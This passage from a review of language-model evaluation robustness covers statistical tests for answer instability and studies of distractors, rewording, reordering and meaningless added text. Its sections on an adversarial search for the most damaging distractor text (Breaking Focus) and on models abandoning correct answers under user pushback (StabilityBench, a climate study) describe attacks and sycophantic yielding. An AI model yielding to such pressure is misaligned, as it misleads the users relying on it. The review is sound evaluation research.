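Zhang and colleagues add a split-sample check for WTD. They divide the answers in each condition into two random halves, use one half to pick the worst 10% of questions, and use the other to measure how far accuracy fell on them. Chance errors that affect which questions are picked in the first half should not carry over to the second. They then swap the halves and average the results over 200 random splits. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this gives a WTD of 12.0 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 18.4), close to the 10.0 from the bootstrap.

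The split removes the bias that comes from using the same answers to select and measure questions, but the selection is still noisy, so some questions in the chosen tenth will not belong to the true worst tenth. Since no other tenth can have a larger average fall than that one, the check tends to understate the true WTD. Ranking the questions with only half the answers increases this understatement.

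The check doesn't work for INS, because noise in any half of the data inflates the measured size of a change. The squared change can be estimated without this inflation. If a researcher estimates Δ twice from separate answers and multiplies the two estimates, the errors cancel on average and the expected product is Δ². Zhang and colleagues use this product to study which questions change most.

Both corrections deal with chance in the model's answers. A different set of questions would also give a somewhat different result. Wang (2025) calls this variation data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Asking the same questions in both conditions reduces this noise, because hard questions then lower both scores. In Wang's example of two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if each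 model's score is treated as a separate sample. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Testing whether the replies changed

INS and WTD apply only when every reply is either right or wrong. A recommendation for treating a patient may be neither, and a researcher may still want to know whether an edit to the prompt changed it. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, ICML, 2025) compares the whole range of replies to the original prompt with the range of replies to the edited one. The null hypothesis is that the edit has no effect, so both prompts produce replies from the same probability distribution. The test has four steps.

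1. Collect k replies to the original prompt and k replies to the edited one.
2. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Measure the similarity of every pair of replies to the original prompt, which shows how much the replies vary anyway. Then measure the similarity of every original reply to every reply to the edited prompt.
3. Calculate how far apart these two collections of similarities are. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. This number is the effect size.
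4. Shuffle all 2k replies into two random groups and repeat the calculation many times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an effect at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If the edit has no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" are arbitrary, so shuffling them should make no systematic difference. A small p-value means that few shuffles produced an effect as large as the real grouping did.

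The same shuffling works on answers scored as right or wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right 18 times out of 20 before an edit and 10 times out of 20 after it. Random shuffling would produce a difference at least that large about 1.4% of the time, which is fairly good evidence if this is the only question tested. With 500 questions, several such differences would appear by chance. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction when running many tests. It divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0001 here. Even a fall from 20 right answers to 10 would not pass, because its p-value is 0.0004. Twenty answers per condition can therefore be enough to show that a model is unstable over a whole benchmark, but not which questions are responsible.

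Rauba and colleagues applied their test to a healthcare question with an added instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, "act as a doctor" gave an effect size of 0.22, which was not significant, and "act as a comedian" gave 0.32, with p below 0.001. These effect sizes are not percentage changes in the replies. Two small collections of similarities differ somewhat by chance, so the effect size is usually above zero even when the instruction has no effect, and it means little without the p-value.

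The test detects only differences that the embeddings capture. Replies recommending 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug could have very similar embeddings, even though the difference could be dangerous. Sound medical advice rewritten in a comedian's voice might differ a lot in tone but recommend the same treatment. Rauba and colleagues caution that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity score.

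Large samples create a different problem, because almost any edit changes a model's probabilities a little, as "Computers are useful" did in the example about Germany's capital. The hypothesis of no change is then false, and a test with enough replies could reject it for nearly any edit. The p-value would then reflect the number of replies more than the importance of the edit.

Rauba and colleagues partly address this by testing two groups of edits to a patient's record. Control edits, such as a new name, should not change the recommendation, while target edits, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group, should change it. The share of control edits that produce a detectable change is the model's false-positive rate, and the share of target edits that do so is its true-positive rate. In their tests, Phi-3 was the best choice when the false-positive rate was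 limited to 1%, and Mistral-7B was the best choice when the limit was 5%.

### Comparing a meaningful edit with a meaningless one

In a plain-language summary of the method, Rauba and colleagues imagine someone who changes their gender in a prompt and gets a different treatment recommendation. Enough repeated sampling could show that the edit changed the replies, but not that gender was the reason. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the wording as well as the patient's gender, and the model might have reacted just as strongly to other new words.

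Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether swapping gendered terms changes a model's answers more often than paraphrasing does. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was medically relevant. In one version they swapped every gendered term. In another, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence without altering gender, changing about the same share of the tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference of about seven questions that is not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

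Given the second figure, most of the flips look like a general sensitivity to wording, though 14.9% alone would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias. This sensitivity is still a fault, because the correct diagnosis was the same in every version, but it needs a different remedy, since training the model to ignore gender would do little to reduce it. Both percentages also include any flips that repeated sampling alone would have produced.

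The result is less clear for a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference (p = 0.038). It was steadier overall, but the gap of about 13 of the 919 questions is some evidence that it reacted to gender as well as to rewording.

The meaningless edit has to be about as large as the meaningful one. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in patients' descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its advice on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases, and when they paraphrased 60%, it changed its advice in 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the model look less sensitive to gender than it is. In one of Yang and colleagues' matched pairs, the gender swap changed a single token and the paraphrase replaced "somewhat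 intense" with "fairly intense". *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a language model to rate the strength of each perturbation and reports the flip rate separately at each level. This allows a comparison between edits to a question and edits to a model's written reasoning.

Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, which had reported that changes in gender and writing style affected models' treatment decisions more than human experts' decisions. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, two Llama 3.1 models and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty and adding colourful language. They compared the edits with matched paraphrases on five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five tests were significant after the Bonferroni correction,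 all for colourful language on the smaller model.

When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with a noise floor, measured by repeatedly sampling the original prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a real effect, but 12 of those 14 did not stand out from the paraphrases. The first comparison tests whether an edit had any effect, and the second tests whether it had more effect than an arbitrary rewording would. Some of the difference between these counts may come from the tests themselves, since the two comparisons used different statistics and the paraphrase test was stricter.

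A null result against paraphrases is also weaker evidence that gender has no effect than it may seem. If some paraphrases accidentally alter the meaning, they cause extra flips and make a gender effect harder to detect. A hundred patients is also a small sample for detecting a small effect, particularly with flip rates, which miss any shift in probability that doesn't change the most likely answer. In simulations, measures that compare the probabilities for each question detected effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But these measures require the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not release.

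Two kinds of edit can flip equally many answers even if a paraphrase pushes some answers one way and some the other, while a gender swap pushes them all the same way. Yang and colleagues tested for such a difference by asking Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Gender swaps flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. But making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which would reduce a 50% probability to 38%. Few answers flipped because the model usually favored one occupation strongly.

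This weakens another of the paper's null results, on DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about hypothetical people. Yang and colleagues report that none of the 14 demographic changes they tested had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase of the same size. These tests compared how much the answers moved, but not in which direction. Describing someone as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama-3.1-70B by 1.0 on average over 70 scenarios. A consistent shift towards "yes" could be a bias even if it were no larger than the scattered effects of paraphrasing, so ruling out bias would require a test of direction.

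## What added text does to answers

On average, misleading text harms answers more than meaningless text does. Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, most of them from 2025, on their benchmark, which adds text to problems from eleven datasets. The added text consists of random documents, unrelated chats, and distractors that a language model wrote for each problem. The datasets cover questions about retrieved documents, hard reasoning problems, alignment tests (such as whether a model falls back on social stereotypes), and customer-service tasks that require software tools.

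| Model | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

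Every model did worst with the written distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on clean problems but fell below gpt-oss-120b with these distractors, so a high score on clean problems doesn't guarantee that a model will resist distraction.

These averages make the losses look larger than ordinary averages would. They are harmonic means, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single very low score can lower the result a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average falls 23 points, from 80.2 without added text to 57.0 with written distractors, while its harmonic mean falls 30. The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one set of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

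The losses were also uneven across datasets. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several retrieved documents, written distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. One likely reason is that a model answering questions about documents is supposed to rely on them, so it treats a plausible false document as evidence. The filter that Lee and colleagues used to remove helpful distractors could let false statements through, so some of the errors may come from models believing them. DeepSeek-R1, however, also lost heavily on AIME, falling from 76.0 to 41.4.

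Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text alone can undermine a model's alignment. Their results table includes an example from a test of survival instinct, where an unrelated chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7. They instead cite BBQ, a benchmark on social stereotypes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%, but the table shows that both falls occurred with written distractors. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%.

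Giving the models tools, such as a document retriever and a calculator, raised their scores on clean problems but lowered them on problems with any of the three kinds of added text. Lee and colleagues suggest that models with tools rely too heavily on whatever text they receive, and that an early mistake then carries over into later steps.

### Searching for the most damaging text

A distractor written in one attempt is unlikely to be the most damaging one for a particular model. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search that makes distractors progressively more damaging. A proxy model writes the distractors, and a victim model answers the multiple-choice questions.

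For each wrong option, the proxy adds text to push the victim towards it. An automatic check discards any version that changes the meaning of the question or makes it too long. The victim then answers each remaining version several times, and r is the share it gets right. If r is 0, the search records the version as a success. Otherwise the version's value is exp(2/r) / depth, where depth is its level in the search. The proxy next adds text to the version with the highest value. At the first level, a version that the victim gets right half the time has a value of about 55, compared with about 7 for one it always gets right, so the search concentrates on versions that the victim already answers inconsistently.

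On a sample of questions, seven models scored an average of 84.3% before the search and 32.3% after it. When the proxy wrote distracting text in one attempt, without a search, the average was 77.4%. When the questions were made longer but kept their meaning, it was 75.7%. Most of the 52-point drop therefore comes from the search, and the result is a worst case, like Jia and Liang's.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped the most, from 89.0% to 18.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up best, going from 87.9% to 49.5%. That is a drop of 38 points, though the paper's text mistakenly gives the remaining accuracy, 49.5%, as the drop. Claude lost 53 points on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, but 11 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

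The same questions tended to be vulnerable in different models. For any two models, the search either succeeded on both or failed on both for about 82% of questions, compared with about 50% expected by chance given success rates between 53% and 59%. Some of the agreement may reflect question difficulty, because the search also counts as successes questions that the victim failed before the proxy added anything.

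### Wrong hints and user pressure

In a conversation, misleading text often comes from the user. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 families with four kinds of "bait": a wrong answer suggested by the user after the model has replied, a false statement before the question (such as "Note: the area is 0" before a geometry problem), the follow-up "Are you sure?", and an on-topic remark that does not give away the answer.

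Besides the flip rate in correctness, they report a degradation rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and a bait makes 12 of those answers wrong and 4 of the other 20 right. The degradation rate is 12/80, or 15%, and the flip rate is 16/100, or 16%, while accuracy falls by only 8 points.

The flip rate is a weighted average of the degradation rate and the rate at which wrong answers become right (4/20 in this example). It can exceed the degradation rate only if wrong answers change more readily than right ones, as Dutta and colleagues found when they compressed models. Kondrup and colleagues report flip rates above degradation rates on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and StrongReject, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. But on these two benchmarks a model grades each answer against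 a rubric, and a flip means that the grade moved by more than 0.3, so the weighted-average relationship no longer strictly holds.

Degradation rates exceeded 15% in every model family and for all four baits, though not on every benchmark. On HealthBench, the on-topic remark had the strongest effect, with a degradation rate of 27.2%. Kondrup and colleagues also placed questions at the end of short simulated conversations that contained hints about the user's first language, education, manner or insurance status. These conversations produced degradation rates above 17% on HealthBench and up to 12.5% on StrongReject.

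The rates are averages over five runs at a temperature of 0.7, with no noise floor subtracted. If a model answers a question correctly 85% of the time, 15% of its correct answers will be followed by a wrong one even when the bait has no effect. The StrongReject results are also less reliable because GPT-4o-mini, which checked whether each altered question still posed the same task, approved only 35% of them, compared with at least 93% on the other three benchmarks. Kondrup and colleagues attribute part of this gap to GPT-4o-mini refusing to handle harmful requests, which would leave the validity of those questions untested.

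UNESCO and University College London studied how language models respond to sustained pressure from users on climate science. They presented their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models were 90% accurate on neutral questions but often gave way when users disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers obtained factual answers from fifteen models and then challenged them repeatedly. Every model eventually adopted an incorrect view from the user.

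That result shows that all fifteen gave way at some point, but not how often. It also depends on how long the pressure lasts, just as a flip rate depends on the number of versions tried. Judging whether a model gives in too easily also requires knowing how it responds to the same pressure when its first answer was wrong, because the user's objection can then help it correct the mistake.

### Distraction and length

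A distractor can mislead a model even if it contains nothing false. To study this, researchers have built problems in which they control the distractors exactly. Yang, Huang and colleagues did so for mathematics with the GSM-DC benchmark, and Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so for logic in *QMFOL*, using newer models.

In these puzzles, a model reads a set of rules and facts and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. A distractor rule shares a term with the real rules but does not affect the answer. For example, in a puzzle about which students on a course can graduate, a distractor could be the rule that every student on the course owns a laptop. A program generates the logic, and a language model translates it into English. The language model then translates the English back into logic, and a theorem prover confirms that the answer has not changed. A manual check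 of 50 puzzles found no inconsistencies.

The benchmark has 2,880 puzzles, with 576 at each of five levels from 0 to 20 distractor rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three of those levels.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 | −1.7 |
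| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.8 | −9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7 | 73.1 | 66.1 | −21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.3 | −26.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 | −13.4 |

The two strongest models hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five fewer puzzles and GPT-5.4 ten fewer, and with one answer per puzzle, sampling could account for both losses. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost far more with reasoning switched off. But reasoning did not protect every model, as Qwen3-32B lost more than any other with its reasoning on.

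Adding twenty distractor rules also makes a puzzle about 600 tokens longer. To test whether the added length alone lowered scores, Zheng and colleagues appended 600 tokens of placeholder text, labelled as unimportant, to the puzzles without distractors. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7% on these, against 76.7% on the originals and 50.3% with twenty distractor rules. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the content of the distractors.

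This is strong evidence for Qwen3-32B, the only model tested. However, the filler was unusually easy to ignore because it came after the puzzle and included a statement that it was irrelevant. The puzzles with distractors may also differ from the originals in more than the added rules. A language model translated each puzzle as a whole, so it could have worded the shared rules differently in the two versions.

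Distractors occasionally helped. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort wrongly answered "unknown" to one puzzle about animals, but answered correctly with five distractor rules added. Changes from right to wrong were more common overall. The filler test compares only average accuracy, so it can't show whether filler corrected some answers and made others wrong.

### Ten blocks of made-up words

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to detect such changes. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight lowercase letters, leaving out any that are common in English, and combined strings from this set into ten blocks of text. A block begins something like "nwz grfogdm qzdk" and continues for about 21,000 characters, or 10,000 tokens. The model receives each block as a separate message before the question. The text contains no facts that could mislead the model and hardly any recognisable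 words for it to copy.

The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA (graduate-level science). The eight models ran with reasoning off, or at the lowest setting if it could not be switched off. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro. INS is the average size of the change per question, and WTD is the average fall on the worst-affected tenth of questions, both after subtracting the noise floor.

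| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change, in points | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
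| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

gpt-4.1 is the clearest case. Its accuracy did not change at all, yet on the fifty questions that the made-up words hurt most, its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 percentage points. Other questions improved enough to make up the difference.

Adding meaningless text changed average accuracy by less than 2.5 points in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, across four benchmarks. In the other four combinations, Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.0 on GPQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA, and gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 on GPQA, though nothing in the text's content could explain that gain.

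Added text hardly changed the answers to most questions. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most together account for 88.3% of the total change. gpt-5.5 was the steadiest of the models without reasoning, with an INS of at most 4.9 and a WTD of at most 12.2 on any benchmark. gpt-4.1 also had a low INS and WTD on Humanity's Last Exam, but it was right only 3.8% of the time there.

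Adding made-up words to a question could either introduce or correct an error in gpt-5.4's answer. Asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, the model correctly said Liverpool, but it changed its answer to Napoli when the words were added. Asked which of ten letters, described as vowels, lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which is not a vowel. With the made-up words, it correctly chose E.

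Zhang and colleagues had gpt-5.5 compare right and wrong answers on the questions where gpt-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation slips made up 62% of the new errors and 37% of the errors that disappeared. Answering a different question from the one asked made up 6% of the new errors and 21% of those that disappeared. Some of the accuracy changes must be sampling noise, since each condition had only 20 answers.

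### Which questions change

The affected questions largely differ from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes on each MMLU-Pro question had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02), where 1 means that the changes rise and fall together and 0 means no relationship. Of the fifty questions that degraded most in one model, a tenth of the total, about eight were also among the fifty that degraded most in another, compared with about five expected by chance.

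Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable theirs were. They split each model's answers into random halves, calculated the changes from each half separately, and correlated the two sets of changes. The average correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The measurements were noisier on Humanity's Last Exam, with an average of 0.50.

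This differs from the 82% agreement that Huang and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Their search tailored the added text to each question and model, and such a search can probably exploit a tempting wrong option in any model. Made-up words do not favour any option, and how they disturb a calculation presumably depends on details that differ between models, so testing one model with them does not show which questions will fail in another.

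Ambiguous wording does not explain the changes either. Three judge models flagged questions that had more than one reasonable reading or lacked necessary information. The number of flags was unrelated to how much gpt-5.4's accuracy changed, or in which direction.

The model's uncertainty was a better predictor of the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the chance of a correct answer without added text. This value is largest when s is 0.5 and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Its rank correlation with the squared change was a modest 0.21, though sampling noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. Uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with the direction of the change.

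Simple arithmetic suggests why uncertainty should predict the size of added text's effect. If the text shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by a small amount η, the probability of a correct answer, s, changes by about η × s(1 − s). A shift of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. The direction of the change depends on the sign of η, which s(1 − s) doesn't predict. Its value is the same whether the model gets a question right 30% or 70% of the time. At 50%, where it is largest, the model has as much room to get better as to get worse.

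Uncertain questions may also receive a bigger push, meaning a larger η. Zhang and colleagues found the same correlation of 0.21 when they measured changes in log-odds, a scale on which a given push produces the same change whatever the starting probability. They take this as a sign that room to change is not the whole explanation. With so few answers per question, however, confident questions would look steadier than they are even on this scale. For example, a fall in an answer's probability from 99.9% to 99.7% is a log-odds change of 1.1, but 20 answers in each condition would almost always show no change.

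### Kind of text, length and reasoning

The made-up words were deliberately artificial, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages and a history of twenty other questions with answers. All three changed individual answers. The question-and-answer history gave the highest INS on both benchmarks in this test, perhaps because it looks most like the task. The made-up words gave the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA, so no kind of text was always the most harmful.

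Different kinds of added text affected some of the same questions. Across kinds of text, the changes had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The average was 0.70 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model whose answer probabilities can be read without sampling. A question's fragility therefore seems to depend on the pairing of question and model more than on the question or the added text alone.

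Adding even ten tokens of made-up words made answers on MMLU-Pro noticeably unstable. Longer text generally made the instability worse, but gpt-5.5's WTD levelled off after 100 tokens, while gpt-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. For gpt-5.4, the changes from 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those from 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those from 10,000. For gpt-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. A short test therefore can't identify the questions whose answers will become unstable in a long conversation.

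Reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Moving gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply lowered both measures and brought it close to gpt-5.5. Going from medium to high effort did not lower WTD further for either model. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes answered the wrong question or applied the wrong rule.

Asking gpt-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro its INS fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. The benefit was smaller on SimpleQA, where WTD fell from 11.8 to 7.6. Working through a problem can help a model catch arithmetic errors, but it is less useful for recalling facts.

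Lee and colleagues report the opposite pattern for distractors, with accuracy falling as a model spent more tokens on reasoning. They argue that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to build on misleading text. This is plausible, but models also tend to reason longer on harder problems, which would lower accuracy by itself. Zheng and colleagues' logic puzzles allow a more direct comparison because they tested the same model on the same distractors with and without reasoning. GPT-5.4 lost 1.7 points with high reasoning effort and 13.4 without reasoning. However, those distractor rules were true within the puzzle, so the results don't show whether reasoning also protects a model from false documents.

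### How instability grows during training

A model's answers don't necessarily become more stable as it becomes more accurate in training. Zhang and colleagues tested released versions of Olmo-3-7B from throughout its training on the original MMLU benchmark, with 1,000 tokens of made-up words added. They read the probability of the correct option directly, so these results contain no sampling noise.

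Instability emerged gradually during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. It rose sharply at the start of midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data, and then settled at a lower level. Fine-tuning on example answers changed accuracy only modestly but made the model considerably less stable. The next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised both accuracy and instability.

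Two other families showed the same rise after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before post-training | 72.5% | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 73.8% | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B, before post-training | 58.5% | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B, after | 78.5% | 8.4 | 40.7 |

For gemma-4-12B, part of the increase may come from its higher accuracy, since it has more correct answers that can become wrong. Accuracy can't explain much of the increase for Qwen3.5-9B, whose WTD rose by more than half while its accuracy barely moved. Post-training also changed which questions were fragile. In gemma-4-12B, the correlation between the changes before and after post-training was only 0.01.

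Training data may matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Olmo-3-7B midtrained on different data from the same early version, which scored 25.4%, about the level of guessing. Mathematics and code raised accuracy to 43.1% and barely changed INS, which went from 5.0 to 5.2. Question-and-answer data raised accuracy to 44.9% and INS to 6.5. The final mixture, which balanced the two, had the highest accuracy (47.4%) and the highest INS (6.9). With one training run per mixture, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that a model can become much more accurate without becoming more sensitive to meaningless text.

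## What rewording, reformatting and reordering do to answers

Changing a prompt's layout can alter a model's answers even when the question's wording stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied details such as capital letters, spaces and the marks that separate the parts of a prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that these choices alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some benchmarks, though a change that large is not typical. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports that inserting an extra space before the answer, or adding the word "Choices:", can change a model's score on a multiple-choice test.

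### The order of the options

Early work on multiple-choice questions also found that reordering the options could change the answers of GPT-4 and InstructGPT. One main cause is that models are biased towards some option letters, according to research summarised in *Bits or permutations?* (2026). But a model without this bias can still give unstable answers.

If each option appears once in every position, a model that always picks the same text picks every letter equally often, so questions with steady answers can't produce a letter preference. The overall spread in how often the model picks each letter therefore equals the flip rate multiplied by the spread among the questions that flipped. If the flipped answers are divided evenly among the letters, the overall spread is zero no matter how many answers change.

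Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, in the original order and in one shuffled order. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
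| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |

No model significantly favoured any letter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 130 correct answers and gained 129, so its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points although a quarter of its results changed.

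Shuffling probably caused only a small part of that change, because Ku took one answer per version. In a separate test, Ku asked the same model each identical question five times, and all five answers matched on only 44.6% of questions. Five answers that don't all match contain at least four mismatched pairs out of ten, so two identical requests produced different answers at least 22% of the time. Some of those mismatches are between two wrong answers, so we can't calculate exactly how often correctness changes between identical requests, but the rate is clearly high.

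GPT-5's results barely changed, partly because it made so few errors. *Bits or permutations?* describes Tamba's test of every answer order on four commercial models. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors to reveal a bias.

### Splitting difficulty from sensitivity

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested a wider range of edits on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. Word-level edits include typing errors and split words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The edits also include paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The edited questions kept all the information needed to answer them in 99.8% of cases, according to checks by a language model and, for the riskiest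 edits, by three experts.

The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
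| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Taking the worst of several noisy scores exaggerates these drops somewhat. Word-level edits still lowered every model's score by a similar amount, regardless of size, while paraphrases noticeably lowered only GPT-5's. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing by a language model may make a question easier by standardising its wording. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only a little steadier, reducing its average loss under the most harmful word-level edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

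Romanou and colleagues also split each model's results into a part that reflects how hard the questions are and a part that reflects the prompt. Let p(i) be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and let A be its overall accuracy. A set of right-or-wrong results has a variance of A(1 − A), and this variance has two parts:

A(1 − A) = [variance of p(i) across questions] + [average of p(i)(1 − p(i))]

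The variance across questions measures difficulty, because it is large when the model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) measures sensitivity to the prompt and is zero if no result changes. The brittleness score is the sensitivity part divided by the total. If a model always gets six of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right under half of the versions, its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.21. The sensitivity part is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05, which gives a brittleness score of 24%.

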